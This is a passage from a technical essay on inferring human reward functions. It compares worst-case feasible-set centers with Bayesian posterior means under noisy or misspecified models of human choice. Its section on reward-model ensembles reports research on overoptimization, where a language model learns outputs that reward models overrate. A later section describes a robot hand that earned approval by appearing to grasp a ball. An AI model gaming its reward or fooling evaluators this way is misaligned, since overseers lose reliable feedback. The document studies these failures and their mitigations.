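Later work moved toward probabilities. In *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) point out that the earlier methods implicitly assume a uniform prior and that errors in people's answers carry forward. They treat the feasible set as a probability distribution so that they can include response errors and better priors when choosing questions. Sauré and Vielma (2019) went further by describing the unknown weights with a normal distribution and updating it approximately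 after every answer, according to *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026). This keeps much of the simple geometry of the older methods while allowing for mistakes. So researchers who began with feasible sets adopted Bayesian ideas largely to deal with human error, not because a test had shown that centers are worse.

### Predicting a system with two possible models

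*Minimax Adaptive Estimation for Finite Sets of Linear Systems* (Kjellqvist and Rantzer, 2022) directly compares a worst-case estimate with a posterior mean, though in engineering and not for rewards. It uses two models of a changing number, one in which the number keeps its sign at every step and one in which it flips, with a random disturbance added each time. An observer who doesn't know which model is right has to predict the next value from noisy measurements.

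For each model, a standard method called a Kalman filter gives the best prediction. After five steps of the simulation, the predictions were −2.34 if the sign stays the same and 1.50 if it flips. The accumulated misfit to the measurements, c, was 3.56 for the first model and 8.11 for the second, so the first model, which was the true one, fit the data better.

The Bayesian estimator averages the two predictions, weighted by the probability of each model. The minimax estimator instead limits the worst-case gain γ, which is the largest possible ratio of the prediction error to the total size of the disturbances. In this example, a prediction y guarantees a gain of γ if, for both models,

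(y − x)² ≤ c·(γ² − 1.62),

where x is the model's own prediction and 1.62 is the variance of its error. The minimax prediction balances the two inequalities. Its gain is 1.51, and Kjellqvist and Rantzer note that the Bayesian estimator can't guarantee this figure.

We can also use their numbers to calculate how much worse the minimax prediction does on average, if the noise is normally distributed and the two models were equally likely at the start.

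| Estimator | Prediction | Guaranteed gain | Expected root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | −0.81 | 1.51 | 2.06 |
| Bayesian average | −1.98 | 1.76 | 1.69 |

The minimax prediction improves the guarantee by 14% but raises the root mean square error by 22%. The Bayesian average gives the sign-flipping model a probability of only 9%, so it stays close to the other model's prediction. The minimax prediction moves much further toward the sign-flipping model's prediction.

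The published comparison uses one simulated run of a very simple system and covers only the gain, which the minimax estimator is designed to minimize. As data accumulate, the misfit of the wrong model grows, and the minimax estimator behaves more like the Kalman filter for the right one. Kjellqvist and Rantzer suggest running the minimax estimator alongside another estimator as a check. If the other estimator's guaranteed gain is much worse, its predictions may be very sensitive to errors in the assumed noise. An observer who prefers the posterior mean of a reward function could likewise compute the Chebyshev center as a check.

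### Ensembles of reward models

Language model developers who train several reward models on the same human judgments face a similar choice. They can score a response by the average of the models' scores or by the lowest. Using the lowest score is meant to protect against overoptimization, in which the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates.

Coste and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. In some runs, 25% of the preference labels were wrong. When the system sampled several responses and returned the one with the highest score, using the lowest score among the smaller models or penalizing their disagreement practically eliminated overoptimization and improved results by up to 70%. With reinforcement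 learning, these methods reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. These gains are relative to a single reward model, so they support using several models more clearly than they support using the lowest score instead of the average.

In the same year, Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles reduce the problem but don't remove it. Reward models that looked equally good on familiar data gave very different scores once the language model's behavior had changed. Ensembles worked better when their members differed from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in the final training stage. But in some cases all the members made the same kind of mistake, so combining their scores didn't help.

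Averaging reward models does not remove the errors they share. Suppose each model's error on a response is the sum of a part that all the models share and an independent part of its own, both normally distributed with variance 1. A single model's error then has a variance of 2. Averaging five models lowers it to 1.2, but no number of models can lower it below 1. The lowest of five scores has an error variance of about 1.45, so it ranks responses less reliably than the average does. Taking the minimum helps only if the models disagree more about the responses they overrate.

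Like maximin return, the minimum depends on where each model's scores have their zero point, which comparisons don't reveal. Suppose one model scores responses A and B at 3 and 1, and another scores them at 0 and 1. The average favors A, while the minimum favors B. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores doesn't affect any comparison between A and B, but it changes the minimum to favor A. The average still favors A. Developers therefore have to put the models' scores on a common baseline before they take the minimum.

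We can learn little about the Chebyshev center from these experiments, because an ensemble is not a feasible set. An ensemble usually contains a handful of models that fit the data imperfectly and depend on the training procedure, rather than every reward function that fits the choices. The lowest of their scores is therefore not a true worst case. Even if five models and the true reward function were independent draws from the same posterior, the true reward of a response chosen without using the scores would be below all five scores one time in six. This can happen more often if the language model searches for responses with high scores or if the reward models share mistakes.

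The ensemble's average isn't necessarily a posterior mean either, because training a model several times doesn't generally produce samples from a posterior. In 2026 tests by Baur and colleagues, averaging separately trained models did far worse than training one model on all the feedback.

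## What one mistaken choice does to the set

Suppose the behavior model is right except that the person accidentally picks the worse option in 5% of choices. Each wrong choice adds a constraint that the true reward function violates. The probability that 50 choices are all correct is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08, so an observer who treats all 50 as hard constraints excludes the true reward function about 92% of the time. The probability of exclusion rises with each additional choice and passes one half at the fourteenth.

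A 5% error rate is also low. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people who face the same risky choice twice choose the same option only about 75–85% of the time. If errors are independent and equally likely on every question, that corresponds to an error rate of 8% to 15%. Even at 8%, the chance that all 50 choices are correct is only about 1%.

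### A small radius around the wrong point

Suppose the true weights in the triangle example are (1.5, 1.2). The bundle is then worth 2.7, so the person made a mistake by choosing the reference good, which is worth 1. The feasible set still has a radius of 0.707, but its center, (0.5, 0.5), is 1.22 from the true weights, so the error guarantee fails. The observer sees no sign of a problem because the three answers are consistent with one another.

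Next, the person correctly takes one unit of feature 1 over the reference good, which requires w1 ≥ 1. Together with w1 + w2 ≤ 1 and w2 ≥ 0, this leaves only the point (1, 0). The radius is now zero, which would normally mean that the observer knows the weights exactly, but the true error has grown to 1.30. If the person then correctly takes one unit of feature 2 over the reference good, no weights fit all five answers, so the observer can at least tell that something is wrong. The radius is most misleading just before the set becomes empty, when the answers nearly contradict each other.

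The same answers do not make a posterior collapse. Suppose the prior is uniform over the square where both weights lie between 0 and 2, and the person picks an option that is better by g with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2g)). The mistaken answer then had a probability of about 3% under the true weights.

| Answers | Chebyshev center | Radius | Actual error | Posterior mean | Expected error (root mean square) | Actual error |
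|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 1.22 | (0.69, 0.69) | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Feature 1 over reference good | (1, 0) | 0 | 1.30 | (0.96, 0.65) | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Feature 2 over reference good | none | none | none | (0.92, 0.92) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The posterior mean moves toward the truth with each correct answer. The expected error rises slightly after the last answer, which is sensible because that answer conflicts with the third. But much of the posterior mean's accuracy comes from the prior, whose mean of (1, 1) is only 0.54 from the truth. After five answers, the posterior mean is still further from the truth than the prior mean was.

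The result also depends on how the likelihood models mistakes. The logistic model treats the last two answers as weak evidence because the options were close in value. For accidents such as pressing the wrong button, a suitable model is one in which the person errs 5% of the time, however much the options differ in value. With that likelihood and the same prior, the posterior mean after five answers is (1.43, 1.43), with an error of only 0.24. But after three answers its error was 1.17, because the model weighted the mistaken answer as heavily as any other.

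### Making room for mistakes

An observer who wants to keep a feasible set can enlarge it in several ways. Let δ be the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one, so that an error-free answer requires w·δ ≥ 0.

- **A fixed shortfall.** Every answer may be wrong by up to t, which gives w·δ ≥ −t.
- **A slack budget.** Answer k may be wrong by its own amount ε_k ≥ 0, but these amounts may add up to at most Γ.
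- **A limit on wrong answers.** Up to k answers may be wrong by any amount, so the observer keeps every set of weights that violates at most k constraints.

To compare their effects, we use the same outer bound for each and again let both weights lie between 0 and 2. Before any answers, the square of possible weights has its center at (1, 1) and a radius of 1.41. The table gives the radius after all five answers.

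| Repair | Smallest setting that fits the answers | Radius | Smallest setting that keeps the true weights | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shortfall | t = 0.33 | 0 | t = 1.7 | 1.41 |
| Slack budget | Γ = 1 | 0.71 | Γ = 1.7 | 1.20 |
| Limit on wrong answers | 1 | 1.18 | 1 | 1.18 |

Raising t only until the answers fit is dangerous. At t = 1/3, a single point remains, (0.67, 0.67), which is 0.99 from the true weights, so the observer is again certain of a wrong answer. The set includes the true weights only if t is at least 1.7, the size of the actual mistake. The guarantee is then valid, but the radius is as large as it was before the person answered anything, because a shortfall large enough to cover the one mistake is allowed on every other answer too.

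The slack budget avoids part of this problem, because slack used on one answer is no longer available for the others. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, use it to learn how a homelessness agency weighs fairness against efficiency. They argue that it is less conservative than the limit on the number of wrong answers that Bertsimas and O'Hair had used, because it allows a mistake only when the two options are close in value. This helps if people mostly err on close choices. Here the person made one large mistake, and the limit on wrong answers gives a set whose center, (1.17, 1.17), is closer to the truth, at a distance of 0.33 compared with 0.74 for the slack budget.

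Someone still has to choose Γ. Vayanos and colleagues suggest deriving it from a noise model. If the person's valuation of each option varies with a standard deviation of σ, they set

Γ = 2σ√K·erf⁻¹(2p − 1)

for K answers and a desired probability p that the budget is large enough, where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function. For 10 answers and p = 0.95, this gives 7.4σ. The formula treats the errors as if they could cancel, but the slacks can't be negative, so they only add up. When the options differ by about 1.06σ, the expected slack that the true weights need is about 0.24σ per answer. For 10 answers that is 2.4σ, well within the budget. For 400 answers it is 96σ, and the formula allows only 47σ. The rule is therefore generous for the short questionnaires that Vayanos and colleagues have in mind but can exclude the truth when there are hundreds of close questions.

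### Using the error rate

An observer who knows how often a person errs can use that rate to set the limit on wrong answers. With a 5% error rate and independent errors, a person has a 96% probability of making at most five mistakes in 50 choices. The weights that violate at most five of the 50 constraints therefore form a confidence set, which contains the true weights with at least that probability. The observer can then discard a weight vector only if at least six answers contradict it, rather than just one.

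Such a set is also awkward to compute with. In the triangle, allowing one wrong answer leaves the square where both weights are at least 1, plus the isolated points (1, 0) and (0, 1). With 50 answers, there are about 2.4 million ways to ignore up to five of them, and each can leave a different region. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) describes how to avoid listing all these choices by giving each answer a yes-or-no variable that reverses its constraint. The search then becomes an integer program, which can still be slow to solve.

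Researchers who elicit people's attitudes to risk use similar relaxations. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2023) examines both a limit on total slack and a limit on the number of mistaken responses.

Another way to use the error rate is to ask each question several times and keep the majority answer. With five repetitions, a 5% error rate falls to about 0.12% per question, and all 50 majority answers are correct with 94% probability. The observer can then go back to hard constraints, but needs 250 answers instead of 50. This works only if the errors are independent, because someone who has misunderstood a question may give the same wrong answer five times.

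*Conformal Inverse Optimization* (2024) sets the size of the set without needing an error rate. It fits a single estimate to some of the recorded decisions, then uses the others to size a region around that estimate so that the region covers a chosen share of new decisions. In its experiments, decisions that were robust over the whole region were better than those based on the single estimate. But a region that covers most decisions may not contain the one reward function behind them, so its radius doesn't bound the error in the estimate of a person's true weights.

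### The augmented suboptimality loss

Instead of enlarging the set, an observer can look for the weights that violate the constraints least. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues do this by relaxing the incenter, the point farthest from the set's boundary. Their program for the incenter requires each chosen option to beat every alternative by a margin d, which is larger for alternatives that differ more from the chosen option. When the answers conflict, no weights can provide all these margins. The relaxed program lets each answer fall short and charges for the shortfall. For a single comparison, the charge is

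max(0, d − w·δ).

This is the augmented suboptimality loss. The estimate is the w that minimizes the average loss over all answers plus κ·R(w), where R(w) is a penalty, such as the squared length of w, and κ sets its strength. With many alternatives, the loss uses the one with the largest shortfall. The problem remains convex, and a support vector machine that tolerates training errors uses almost the same formula.

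The margin penalizes weights of zero, which would otherwise always fit the choices perfectly. Without the margin, the penalty for w is the regret of the person's own choice if w were true, which an observer can compute without knowing the true weights.

To apply the loss to the five answers, we keep the reference good's weight at 1 and set d to the distance between the two options' features. The average loss is then the same everywhere in the square where both weights lie between 1 and 2, and it is higher at all other points with weights from 0 to 2. The true weights are in that square, so the mistake no longer excludes them. Adding a small penalty on the length of w selects the corner nearest zero, (1, 1), which is 0.54 from the true weights. With so few answers, the choice of a point within the square depends on the penalty, much as it would depend on a prior.

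The loss produces an estimate even when the feasible set is empty, and it is quick to compute. In the noisy test by Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues, it took 241 seconds, compared with 6,192 for a method that fits the observed decisions directly. The observer loses the error guarantee, because the method reports neither a radius nor a posterior variance. The penalty also grows in proportion to the size of a mistake, so one large mistake can outweigh several small correct answers.

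### When every demonstrator falls short

A fixed shortfall makes more sense for whole demonstrations than for single answers, because an observer may know roughly how good a demonstrator is. Kim and colleagues use this idea in their 2026 method, which keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's regret is within the declared limit.

They prove two results about the regret that an optimal policy would have under the reward functions still in the set. This regret is zero when the policy is optimal under all of them. The first result applies when some mixture of the demonstrators visits states and takes actions about as often as the optimal policy does. The regret is then at most the total difference in these frequencies plus the average declared limit. The second result doesn't need demonstrators who are close to optimal, but it requires that for every badly wrong reward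 function, at least one demonstrator's limit rules it out. A generous limit rules out little, so the limits have to be nearly tight as well as valid.

In one experiment, demonstrators moved through a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each knew a different one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the regret of the optimal policy under the learned reward function fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method, which fits one reward function to all the demonstrations by likelihood, regret fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a small language model on arithmetic problems with five tools, where each demonstrator could use only one tool correctly. With all five demonstrators, the learned model preferred the correct response to a nearly correct one 75% of the time, while the maximum entropy method averaged 32%.

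This is good evidence for declared limits when demonstrators have consistent gaps in their knowledge. A demonstrator who doesn't know a shortcut misses it every time, and a likelihood that treats each step as a separate noisy choice counts every repetition as further evidence that the long way is better. This result doesn't test random error. It also doesn't test the Chebyshev center, because Kim and colleagues selected the feasible reward function that most favored the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy.

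This all depends on the declared limits being true. When nobody knows them, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild values and gradually lowering them, while monitoring how well the learned reward performs and how badly it violates the constraints. The triangle shows the risk of lowering them too far. With the five answers, the same procedure could end at t = 1/3, where the constraints only just hold, long after it has excluded the true weights.

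### Choosing between a bound and a noise distribution

A bound on the error is better founded than a noise distribution when the observer has evidence about the largest possible mistake but not about how mistakes occur. For example, a delivery company's records may show that a driver's routes never take more than ten minutes longer than the best route. This limits the driver's regret, at least if only time matters. But the records may not show whether the driver's detours are independent of one another or whether longer detours are rarer, and the logistic model assumes both.

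Errors that depend on each other can badly distort a posterior. Suppose the person in the triangle misreads the offer and takes the reference good over the bundle ten times in a row. Under the logistic model, each answer is 27 times as likely if both features are worthless as under the true weights. Together, the ten answers favor the hypothesis that both are worthless by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁴, and no realistic number of correct answers would make up for that. With a fixed shortfall, the ten answers give the same constraint ten times, so the set is no smaller than after one. The other two repairs lack this protection, since the slack budget would have to rise from 1.7 to 17, and the limit on wrong answers from one to ten, to allow for all ten errors.

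For occasional accidents, a noise distribution is usually better than a bound on the loss. If a person can press the wrong button however much is at stake, the only valid bound on a single answer is the largest loss that any question allows, and the observer may learn nothing from the answers with that bound. The observer can more easily learn how often such accidents happen by repeating some questions and counting how often the answers change. Chen and Liu estimate the noise level and the person's preferences together from the same answers.

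The answers give only the smallest shortfall that makes them consistent, not a valid bound on the true shortfall, which may be much larger. In the triangle, the smallest consistent shortfall is 0.33 and the true one is 1.7. Lazzati and Metelli's guarantee requires every piece of feedback to be true of the person's reward function, so a user who relies on the radius needs a reason from outside the data to believe that the bound holds.

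## When the model of human choice is wrong

Random mistakes matter less as choices accumulate, provided the observer models them roughly correctly. Other errors push the observer's estimate in the same direction each time. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The store sells an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheap, plain pack with more peanuts, but the shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts, and it will become more certain of this each time the shopper repeats the purchase.

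Suppose the plain pack is worth 1 more to the shopper than the flashy one, and the observer knows only that the difference lies between −2 and 2. The shopper notices the plain pack on 41% of visits and picks it on 73% of those, as the logistic model predicts for a difference of 1. The shopper therefore buys the plain pack on 30% of all visits. If the observer has the right noise model but assumes the shopper always sees both packs, the only difference that fits this figure is −0.85.

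Under a uniform prior, the posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.22 after 100 visits and 0.07 after 1,000, and its mean approaches −0.85. After 1,000 visits, the purchases are more than 10¹⁷⁰ times as likely under −0.85 as under the true value, so the true value's probability, though never exactly zero, is too small to correct the estimate. In general, a posterior concentrates on the reward functions whose predicted choice frequencies come closest to the real ones, even if the true reward function isn't among them.

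Another observer might assume only that each purchase falls short of the best one by at most t. The shopper buys each pack at least once, so the difference must lie between −t and t, and the Chebyshev center of that range is 0.

To compare these cases, let F be the feasible set, r* the true reward function and f the member of F closest to it. For the center c with radius R, the triangle inequality gives

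d(c, r*) ≤ d(c, f) + d(f, r*) ≤ R + (distance from r* to F).

The observer can compute R but not the distance from r* to F, which depends on the truth. The same bound holds for the posterior mean if we replace R with the posterior mean's worst error over F. The first row of the table assumes enough visits to know the 30% exactly.

| Behavior model | Differences that fit | Center | Radius | Distance from truth to set | Actual error |
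|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice, sees both packs | −0.85 | −0.85 | 0 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Shortfall of at most 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shortfall of at most 1.5 | −1.5 to 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |

The posterior mean under a uniform prior equals the Chebyshev center in every row, so the error here depends on the behavior model and not on which estimate is used.

Under hard constraints, an observer who includes an option the person never considered adds a constraint that the true reward function may violate. An observer who leaves out an option the person did consider only loses a constraint, so the set of reward functions that fit is larger than necessary but still contains the true one.

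Freedman and colleagues tested such errors with a noisy behavior model and a robot that plans on the posterior mean. In four small grid worlds, the median regret was zero for every type of error, because the wrong belief usually led to the same behavior as a correct one. But regret was far higher when the person's options didn't include the best one and the person and the robot each considered options the other didn't. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the person's choice for the option that is worst under the true reward function, and so learns nearly the opposite of what the person wants.

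In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the person demonstrated a long route that crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had rejected the lava-free route, and its regret was 0.666. Its posterior was also less certain than it would have been with the right set of options, which gave some indication of a problem.

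### False beliefs

People also choose badly when they are wrong about what an option contains. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback.

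Let w1 be the value of grasping the ball and w2 the value of holding the hand in front of it, with both weights between −1 and 1. The true weights are (1, 0). Suppose an evaluator gives a rating of 1 both to a grasp and to a clip in which the hand only hides the ball. An observer who assumes the ratings reflect what really happened concludes that the weights are (1, 1). This is the only point that fits, so it is both the Chebyshev center and the posterior mean. The radius is 0, but the error is 1. A robot acting on this estimate has no reason to grasp the ball if hovering in front of it is easier.

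Lang and Forré propose treating the feedback as a rating of what the evaluator believed had happened. Both ratings then imply that w1 = 1 but don't determine w2, so the set is the segment from (1, −1) to (1, 1). This set contains the true weights, but its radius is 1. To learn w2, the observer needs a clip in which the evaluator can tell that the hand is only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about all the clips linearly span every combination of features that can occur.

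Nobody can write down a person's beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré therefore define a looser requirement called covering, which the assumed belief model meets if it can represent everything the true one could. They suggest building such models from large pretrained AI models, but their results are theoretical.

The posterior has an advantage when the observer has some idea of what the person believes. De Font-Reaulx notes that if a system already has evidence that Ben hates anchovies, it can infer that he probably took the can by mistake. A prior over both beliefs and values can weight such evidence by its strength, whereas a feasible set can use it only as a hard constraint, which may be wrong.

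### Means mistaken for ends

Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and eat them for health. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu shot. A system that concludes that she finds vaccination rewarding is wrong, and it cannot infer that she wants to avoid the flu.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage a wrong model of human choice can do. In the paper's model, a person compares two short clips of behavior and judges each by its rewards plus the value of the future its last state makes possible. The standard learning method assumes that only the rewards in the clip count. If the clips are single steps from the same state, then with unlimited data the learned reward of each state equals V plus a constant, where V is the future reward a person can expect from that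 state.

The system collects V again at every step it spends in a promising state, even if it never moves on, so this error doesn't cancel along a trajectory the way potential shaping does.

Their example has three states. The agent spends a long time in a common state with a reward of 0, then reaches a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and from there can move to a goal with a large reward. After the goal, it returns to the common state. The stepping stone has a high value because the goal comes next, so a system that treats value as reward stays there forever. It earns −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can get. If the goal's reward is large enough and the wait in the common state is long enough, mixing even a little value into the learned reward has this effect.

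With unlimited data, the feasible set contains only V plus a constant. All of its members lead to the same behavior, so the center and the mean fail in the same way, and neither the radius nor the posterior variance indicates the error. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value, which in this example can still keep the system at the stepping stone.

### How small an error can matter

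The failures so far were large, and a better behavior model could reduce them. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward function. To measure the distance between two reward functions, they first remove the parts of each that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential shaping. They then scale what remains of each to length 1 and take half the Euclidean distance between them. A distance of 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite order. Almost all pairs are about 0.5 apart.

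Their first negative result covers every behavior model in which choice probabilities change continuously with the reward function, including the standard noisy ones. An arbitrarily small error in the predicted choice probabilities can make the inferred reward function almost the opposite of the true one. This happens when a person is close to indifferent. If someone picks A over B 50.5% of the time, the logistic model implies that A is better by 0.02. If the model's probabilities are off by one percentage point, the observer infers that B is better by 0.02.

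In this example, a system that picks the wrong option loses only 0.02, measured in units of the person's noise. Skalse and Abate use a distance that ignores size, so this error gets the largest possible value. The result is more worrying when people choose almost at random even though the stakes are high, as some do with pension plans.

The second result is that if the observer's discount factor differs from the person's at all, the inferred reward function can be about as far from the true one as an unrelated one would be. This is because potential shaping cancels only for the right discount factor. When the two factors differ by 0.01, shaping by a potential Φ leaves a remainder of 0.01·Φ, which can be arbitrarily large if Φ can.

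If rewards are bounded, however, the center's guarantee weakens only slightly. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a person acts optimally with a discount factor of 0.9 while the observer assumes 0.89. The person's optimal value V(s) is then at most 10 in absolute value. Adding 0.01 times the expected V of the next state to every reward gives each action the same long-run value under a discount factor of 0.89 as it had under 0.9, so the person's behavior is still optimal. This changes no reward by more than 0.1. Dividing all the rewards by 1.1 puts them back between −1 and 1, and the total change is at most about 0.18. The true reward function is therefore within about 0.18 of the feasible set under the maximum norm, and the center's error is at most about R + 0.18.

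This doesn't contradict the theorem. If a reward function consists mostly of shaping, small changes to its rewards can completely change how it ranks policies. But a planner who uses the wrong ranking loses little per step if each reward is only slightly off.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for wrong transition probabilities when rewards may depend on the next state. Suppose a person believes a bet has an even chance of winning or losing x. The bet's expected reward is zero for any x, so nobody can infer x from the person's behavior. An observer who thinks the chance of winning is 51% values the same bet at 0.02x.

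A wrong noise level does much less harm. In the two standard noisy models, it only rescales the inferred reward function, so the ranking of policies stays the same, as Skalse and Abate showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The rescaling matters if the system has to weigh the learned reward against a known cost.

### Missing features

Skalse and Abate suggest that a narrower class of reward functions might avoid some of these errors, but only if the class contains the true reward function. A class that leaves out a feature the person cares about doesn't contain it. Suppose someone looking for an apartment values being near a park at 0.3 and quiet at 0.6, and the observer's model includes only the park. If all the quiet apartments the person has seen are near the park and all the noisy ones are not, the observer learns a weight of 0.9 for the park. The center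 and the mean are both 0.9, and both predict the person's choices perfectly until a noisy apartment near the park comes up, which they overvalue by 0.6.

If quiet varies independently of the park, the posterior mean is the better estimate. Under hard constraints, the person's choices soon contradict each other and the feasible set becomes empty, leaving no Chebyshev center. A noisy likelihood treats the effect of quiet as random error, so the posterior mean can still give the park roughly the right weight relative to other features in the model.

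### Experiments with wrong human models

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also start with a negative result. When actions are continuous, for any finite dataset there is a possible demonstrator who differs very little from the assumed model but for whom the inferred reward parameters are badly wrong. They prove this by changing the demonstrator's behavior at exactly the actions in the dataset, a kind of deviation they consider unlikely in practice.

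Their positive result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters θ, with a constant c that measures the curvature. Roughly, this means that once a higher reward has made an action less attractive, raising that reward further never makes the action more attractive again. The expected squared error of the estimate is then at most

(2/c) × D,

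where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's choice probabilities and the model's. If the model improves, so does the guarantee.

When the model uses the wrong discount factor, they bound D by a multiple of the difference between the assumed and true factors. This bound is too loose to guarantee much. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it allows a D of 7.3, whereas D is only 1.4 when a person always takes the same action and the model gives all four equal probability.

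Their experiments are better evidence than the bound. In three grid worlds, a simulated person chose between a nearby waypoint worth 1 and a more distant goal with an unknown, higher reward, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. Some simulated people underestimated that risk, and others cared too much about the near future. The observer's model included neither bias. The error in the inferred goal reward rose gradually as the person diverged further from the model.

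Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people landing a spacecraft on a pad in a game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate them, then inferred the position of the pad using models that ranged from near-optimal play to this policy. The error was smaller when the model was closer to how the people played.

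These results are encouraging, but each task had only one unknown number, and Hong and colleagues assumed that the data identify it. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real problems and that it is unclear when the concavity condition holds. Hong and colleagues also used the maximum likelihood estimate, so they tested neither the Chebyshev center nor the posterior mean.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found that, in random environments and a driving task, always assuming noisy rationality hurt reward inference far more than people's biases did when the observer knew about them. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a small reward because a larger one is too far away to notice. An observer who assumes that the person considered both concludes that the small reward can't be much smaller than the larger one.

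### Why behavior alone cannot reveal the behavior model

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot learn a person's biases and reward function from the same data without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. An observer who knows the policy π perfectly still knows only that p(R) = π. A planner that always produces π, whatever its input, satisfies this equation for any R. If every planner is allowed, the feasible set therefore contains every reward function.

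In the triangle example, the person may have made all three choices out of habit, in which case any weights fit. Or the person may always pick the worse option. For such a person, reversing the signs of all the weights would explain the choices just as well if the reference good's weight were unknown. But the example fixes that weight at 1, and no weights satisfy the reversed inequalities w1 ≤ 0, w2 ≤ 0 and w1 + w2 ≥ 1. The choices therefore rule out this second possibility only if we assume that the reference good is worth having. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative.

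Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function together. They give three absurd explanations that are nearly as short as any can be:

- The planner always produces π, and every reward is zero.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.
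- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.

Any correct explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce π, and each of these adds only a few lines to π. Also, if p and R explain the behavior, reversing the sign of R and having the planner reverse it back explains it equally well. This adds only two minus signs, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

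The second explanation is more plausible than it looks, because the closed-form centroid assigns exactly the same rewards for an optimal demonstrator who visits every state.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation we would consider reasonable is much longer than these. It has to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle questions of rationality on which people disagree.

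One reply is that program length depends on the programming language, so the reasonable explanation could be the shortest in a language built for the purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to languages that can express basic operations, such as reversing a sign, in a few symbols. They also show that counting running time doesn't remove the problem, nor does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude the three explanations above, but probably not others that divide the complexity differently.

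A better reply is that observers rarely have to rely on simplicity alone. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the result as being about learners with a bias toward joint simplicity, so it may not apply to learners with more specific assumptions. Since people routinely interpret each other successfully, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and that a system would need similar ones.

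Looking inside the decision process might also help. In their example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she probably has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but an observer could tell them apart from the steps of her reasoning, if it were certain what each step refers to.

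The Chebyshev center is more vulnerable to absurd explanations than the posterior mean. Suppose an ordinary planner yields the feasible set F with mean m. The planner that does the opposite yields the mirror image of F. An observer who allows both has a set that is symmetric about zero, so the center is the zero reward function. For a prior that treats R and −R alike, the behavior doesn't change the probability q that the planner is the ordinary one, and the posterior mean is

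q·m + (1 − q)·(−m) = (2q − 1)·m.

At q = 0.99 this is 0.98m, which leads to the same decisions as m. An implausible planner barely changes the mean because the prior gives it little weight, but it changes the center completely as soon as the observer allows for it. However, no amount of behavior can show that q is 0.99 rather than 0.01.

### Combining several behavior models

An observer who can't identify the right behavior model can take the union of the feasible sets under several plausible ones. The guarantee is then more credible, because it holds if any one of the models is right. But the radius is at least as large as it would be under any single model, because the union contains every individual set.

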